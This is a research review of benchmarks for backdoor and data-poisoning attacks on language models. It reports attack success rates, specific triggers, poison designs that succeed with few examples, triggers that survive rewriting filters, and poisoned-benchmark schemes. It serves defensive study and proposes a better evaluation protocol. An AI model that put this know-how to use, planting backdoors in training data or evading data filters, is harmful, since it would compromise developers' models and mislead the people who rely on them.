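Only BackdoorLLM tests defences on language models, and it does so on a single model with 7 billion parameters. TrojAI's test rounds covered more models, but mainly measured whether a detector could tell a poisoned model from a clean one.

BackdoorBench shows why a benchmark should test more than one poison budget. Attacks usually did better against filters when there was more poison, because more poisoned samples got through. But when the defender fine-tuned the model on clean pictures, attack success often rose with the amount of poison and then fell sharply. In one case, the model with 5% poison was already 99% accurate on the clean pictures, so fine-tuning on them changed it little. With 10% poison it was only 92% accurate, and fine-tuning changed it more. A benchmark that used only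 the larger budget would make this defence look better than it is.

### BackdoorLLM: strong on refusals, weak on jailbreaks

Li and colleagues tested five data poisoning attacks on four main models. Attacks meant to make a model comply with harmful requests succeeded 79% to 96% of the time. Using 400 poisoned examples instead of 100 raised success by only 5 to 9 percentage points. Attacks meant to change the tone of a model's answers were less reliable. The rare word "BadMagic" worked as a trigger 65% to 92% of the time, but "Current year: 2024" worked only 5% to 13% of the time.

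The defence tests used Llama 2 and two backdoors, one that made the model refuse ordinary requests and one that made it comply with harmful ones (jailbreaking). The table shows average success across the five attacks.

| Defence | Refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Storing the parameters less precisely | 81.5% | 83.0% |
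| Deleting less important parameters | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing how randomly the model picks words | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |

A company that tested CROW only on the refusal backdoor would think CROW had nearly solved the problem. Li and colleagues suggest that refusals are easier to suppress because the attacker's answer is always the same, whereas jailbroken answers vary with the request. They also suspect that some defences weaken the model's safety training.

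Their table of defences gives an undefended success rate of 96.1% for jailbreaking, but that column is identical, attack by attack, to their results for a different task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The 84.2% above comes from their separate jailbreaking results. Every defence seems to help by at least ten points when compared with the incorrect 96.1%, but only CleanGen clearly helps when compared with 84.2%. The lower baseline also fits their statement that some defences made jailbreaking worse.

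The result for random word choice is also doubtful. The researchers tried a range of settings and kept the best one, which a defender can't do without knowing the trigger. For refusals, they chose a setting so random that it would normally make text incoherent. Yet the reported text quality was identical to that without the defence, so it probably wasn't measured on text generated at that setting.

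The other three attacks in BackdoorLLM change the model's parameters, its activations or the examples in its prompt, so they aren't data poisoning. Li and colleagues tested no defences against them.

### PoisonForge: ten examples and no trigger

For PoisonForge, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned each model on ten poisoned examples and 1,000 harmless ones from 20 tasks. The poisoned examples all came from one other task, such as writing a poem from a title, and their answers mentioned something the attacker wanted to spread, such as Guatemala or the year 1997. A user can trigger the attack just by asking for a poem, without including any special word.

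On the poem task, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across all models and 16 variants. With the best variant for each model, it succeeded more than 70% of the time in 11 of the 12 models, and 91.5% of the time in one 8-billion-parameter model. The inserted subject appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks on average, but in 6.6% in one case. Scores on three tests of general ability changed by about one percentage point on average, so those tests would not reveal the attack.

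The poison's design mattered much more than the model's size. When each poisoned example mentioned a fixed word five times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 26.0% to 57.7%. Asking for longer texts made the attack harder. With one mention per example, the success rate fell from 33.7% for 100-word texts to 11.4% for 1,000-word texts.

Some models learned a general rule from the ten poisoned examples. When the examples contained seven different years, the models used 39 different years on average, most of which had not appeared in the poison. This version succeeded 77.9% of the time, compared with 64.5% for a single fixed year. But with people's names, the varied version succeeded only 12.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% for a single fixed name. A benchmark that used only varied names would make the same models look fairly safe.

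The training method had an even larger effect. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters, and 4.7% when the researchers trained all parameters. Sun and colleagues think that LoRA concentrates the effect of the poison. However, they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, which may explain part of the gap, since the learning rate strongly affected Souly and colleagues' results.

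Sun and colleagues trained a simple program to predict whether an attack's success would be low, medium or high. For new models, it was right 71% of the time on the poem task but only 38% and 48% on the other two tasks. Adding the average length of the user's request and training on more than one task raised those two figures to 83% and 75%. However, three tasks are too few to conclude that request length is what matters.

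### What a score leaves out

Poisoning budgets are difficult to compare between benchmarks. A 1% budget in PoisonForge is ten examples, while a 3% budget in PoisonBench is about 4,800. Neither percentage is very informative without the size of the dataset, because a backdoor's success can depend more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

Even researchers who use the same benchmark can choose different poisoning budgets. Ghitu and Wicker used PoisonBench's attacks to test voting, and poisoned about 10% of the data. The attack meant to make a small OLMo model mention Tesla succeeded 48.9% of the time. In the original benchmark, with 3% poison, the same attack on an OLMo model of that size succeeded 0.8% of the time. Other differences in training may have contributed, but the two results clearly come from different tests.

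The choice of trigger can change a result just as much. Fu and colleagues normally used the phrase "What do you think?". With this trigger, the share of Llama 3's answers mentioning Tesla was only 5.6 percentage points higher than a clean model's, so Llama 3 looked robust. With the trigger "SUDO", the difference was 96.6 points. The target matters too, since the usual trigger raised the share of answers mentioning Trump by 86.1 points.

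A tester must know the trigger to measure an attack's success, but a real defender usually doesn't know it. Even knowing one trigger may not be enough. Fu and colleagues trained models to give unhelpful answers when the prompt named the year 2024 or 2025, and the models did the same for 2026 and 2027, which had not appeared in training.

Attack success rates also need a baseline. In BackdoorLLM, an unpoisoned Mistral model already complied with 84% of harmful requests, so an average attack success of 89% after poisoning is, by itself, weak evidence that the poisoning had an effect. PoisonBench subtracts the clean model's rate, whereas PoisonForge counts every text that mentions the attacker's subject.

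BackdoorBench combines two measures into one score for a defence:

(drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

where a negative drop counts as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 50% without reducing accuracy scores 0.75. So does one that stops the attack completely but lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points. These two defences would suit very different users, and the score can't tell them apart.

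The same benchmark also measures how often a model gives the correct answer when the trigger is present, which the attack success rate does not show. A repaired traffic sign classifier might no longer mistake a stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed limit sign, but mistake it for a yield sign instead. Wu, Chen and colleagues found that defences restored the correct answer less often on datasets with more classes.

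Scoring open-ended text usually requires a list of words or another model as a judge. Word lists miss variants, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would count "Guatemala" but not "Guatemalan". For some attacks, PoisonBench uses a model to score how helpful or truthful each answer is, and defines "attack success" as the drop in the average score. That drop can't be read as a share of harmful answers. A judge's mistakes also limit what a benchmark can detect. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of harmless answers as harmful, a defence that stops every attack will still appear to let 5% through.

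The models are also small by current standards, and their robustness doesn't vary consistently with size. In PoisonBench, larger Qwen 2.5 models were generally easier to poison, while the larger Yi model was more robust. PoisonForge found no clear relationship with size. These results give little basis for predicting how a much larger commercial model would score.

### A good average and one successful attack

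Suppose a developer tests a filter that deletes examples with rare words. The test uses nine published backdoor attacks, all of which use a rare word as the trigger. Each attack succeeds 90% of the time without the filter and 3% of the time with it.

Another attacker reads how the filter works and chooses an ordinary topic as the trigger. This adaptive attack succeeds 93% of the time. The average over all ten attacks is

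(9 × 3% + 93%) / 10 = 12%.

A benchmark that reports only this average would show the filter cutting attack success from about 90% to 12%. If its maintainers then added ten more attacks with rare words, the average would fall to

(19 × 3% + 93%) / 20 = 7.5%.

The filter's score would improve even though neither the filter nor the best attack against it had changed. The 3% figure is useful to a developer who expects attackers to copy old methods, but a developer who expects a determined attacker should plan for 93%.

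The main obstacle to a standard benchmark is that comparable results require every defence to face the same attacks, but an adaptive attacker has to design a new attack for each defence. The results then depend on the attacker's skill and effort, so an attack may fail because it was poorly designed, even if the defence is weak. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it is proven to hold against every attack within a stated limit, but most defences have no such proof.

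Reporting the worst result instead of the average helps, but it tends to overstate an attack's success, because the variant with the highest success rate among many is likely to have been partly lucky. PoisonForge reports the best of 16 variants for each model, and repeated runs with different data typically varied by several percentage points. Rerunning the best variant with new random seeds would give a fairer figure.

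### Every attack needs another trained model

Benchmarks for test-time attacks, such as RobustBench, require much less compute than poisoning benchmarks. The attacker alters the inputs to a trained model, so researchers can train the model once and test it on thousands of altered inputs. An automated search can also use the model's responses to improve the attack, which makes the attack at least partly adaptive.

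A poisoning attack has to take place before or during training, so each trial requires a training run. Testing ten attacks with 100 trials each takes 1,000 runs, and testing a defence that acts before or during training takes another 1,000. An attacker who improves the poison by trial and error needs even more. Schwarzschild and colleagues limited most of their tests to 100 trials for this reason, and some to 25. With 100 trials, a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

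Fine-tuning small models is affordable. PoisonForge's roughly 550 runs took about 275 GPU-hours. Pretraining is on another scale. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter and token, so one model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens needs

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² calculations.

On a GPU that performs 400 trillion useful calculations per second, this takes about 14,000 GPU-hours, roughly 50 times the total for PoisonForge. A hundred trials of a single attack would take 1.4 million GPU-hours.

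Researchers can avoid some of this training by sharing models. BackdoorBench lets anyone download its poisoned models, so a team with a new method for removing backdoors doesn't have to train them again. This doesn't help a team that wants to test a data filter, because it has to train a new model on the filtered data. The shared models also cover only attacks that somebody has already designed.

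### When the benchmark carries the poison

A popular benchmark can become a target because developers look for training data that will raise their scores. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who exploit this. They may offer a training set that improves the score but also plants a backdoor. Or they may publish a benchmark with poisoned test questions, which some developers will train on directly or use to generate similar examples.

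Experiments reported in October 2026 covered two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, three tasks and five scenarios. Benchmark scores rose in all 30 combinations, and the backdoors worked on 82% to 100% of new inputs that contained the trigger. Between 2% and 10% of the original data was poisoned. Scores rose by 2 to 37 percentage points even in the scenario where the attacker supplied only training data and left the benchmark untouched.

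Cleaning the data did not reliably help. Wu, Hong and colleagues had a language model rewrite the poisoned test questions and then removed rewritten examples that were too close to the originals. The backdoors still worked at least 90% of the time. Rewriting removed triggers made of rare or invisible characters, but not triggers that were part of a question's topic or format. A filter for unusual wording caught at most 2.8% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged up to 5% of the clean ones. By the filter's measure, the poisoned text was more ordinary than the clean text.

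The attack was much weaker when the developer trained on preferences between answers, with a success rate of at most 30%. Each combination in the main results comes from a single run, and the researchers didn't test whether real developers would adopt such data. The poison also may not have caused the higher scores, because they were compared with those of a model that had not trained on the supplied data. A clean version of the same data might have raised scores just as much.

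One of the three tasks was MMLU, the test that TrojAI used to check whether a repaired model had kept its abilities. A high score on such a test is therefore not evidence that a model's training data was safe.

### What a common protocol would have to report

Researchers don't yet agree on terms or a protocol. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some papers call an attack stealthy because it is hard to detect, and others because it needs little poison. The review proposes six common measures: attack success, performance on clean inputs, the amount of poison needed, persistence through later training or defences, whether the labels look correct, and how hard the poisoned data or model is to detect.

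These measures describe attacks. A standard for defences would need more, and the table sets out a minimum. Items marked "author's synthesis" follow from the faults described above rather than from a published protocol.

| What to report | Where the proposal comes from |
|---|---|
| The number of poisoned examples, their share and the size of the dataset | Schwarzschild and colleagues show why a percentage alone is not enough |
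| The total length of the poisoned text | Author's synthesis |
| Results for several poison budgets | BackdoorBench |
| Randomly chosen targets, the same for every method, with repeated training and error margins | Schwarzschild and colleagues |
| Attack success, clean performance, persistence and ease of detection | Fendley and colleagues |
| The clean model's rate of the same behaviour | PoisonBench |
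| At least one adaptive attack on each defence | Cinà and colleagues |
| The computing time and number of attempts allowed to the adaptive attacker | Author's synthesis |
| The worst result, repeated with new random seeds | Author's synthesis |
| The judge's error rate on answers that people have checked | Author's synthesis |
| Confirmation that the defender chose all settings without knowing the trigger | Author's synthesis, based on TrojAI's hidden test models |

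A benchmark could meet these requirements by combining a fixed set of attacks with an open challenge. This combination is also the author's synthesis. The fixed set would allow comparisons between defences and over time. In the challenge, other teams would receive the full description of each defence and a stated amount of computing time to break it. The time limit would make the computation spent on adaptive attacks predictable, but whether a team broke a defence would still depend partly on its skill.

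Pretraining would need a separate arrangement, because few research groups could afford even one trial. An AI company or a public institute could pretrain a small number of clean and poisoned models and share them, keeping some triggers secret for testing. Other researchers could compare detection, removal and post-training on these models. Comparing filters for pretraining data would still require training a new model for each filter, unless researchers find a cheaper test that reliably matches the results of full training.
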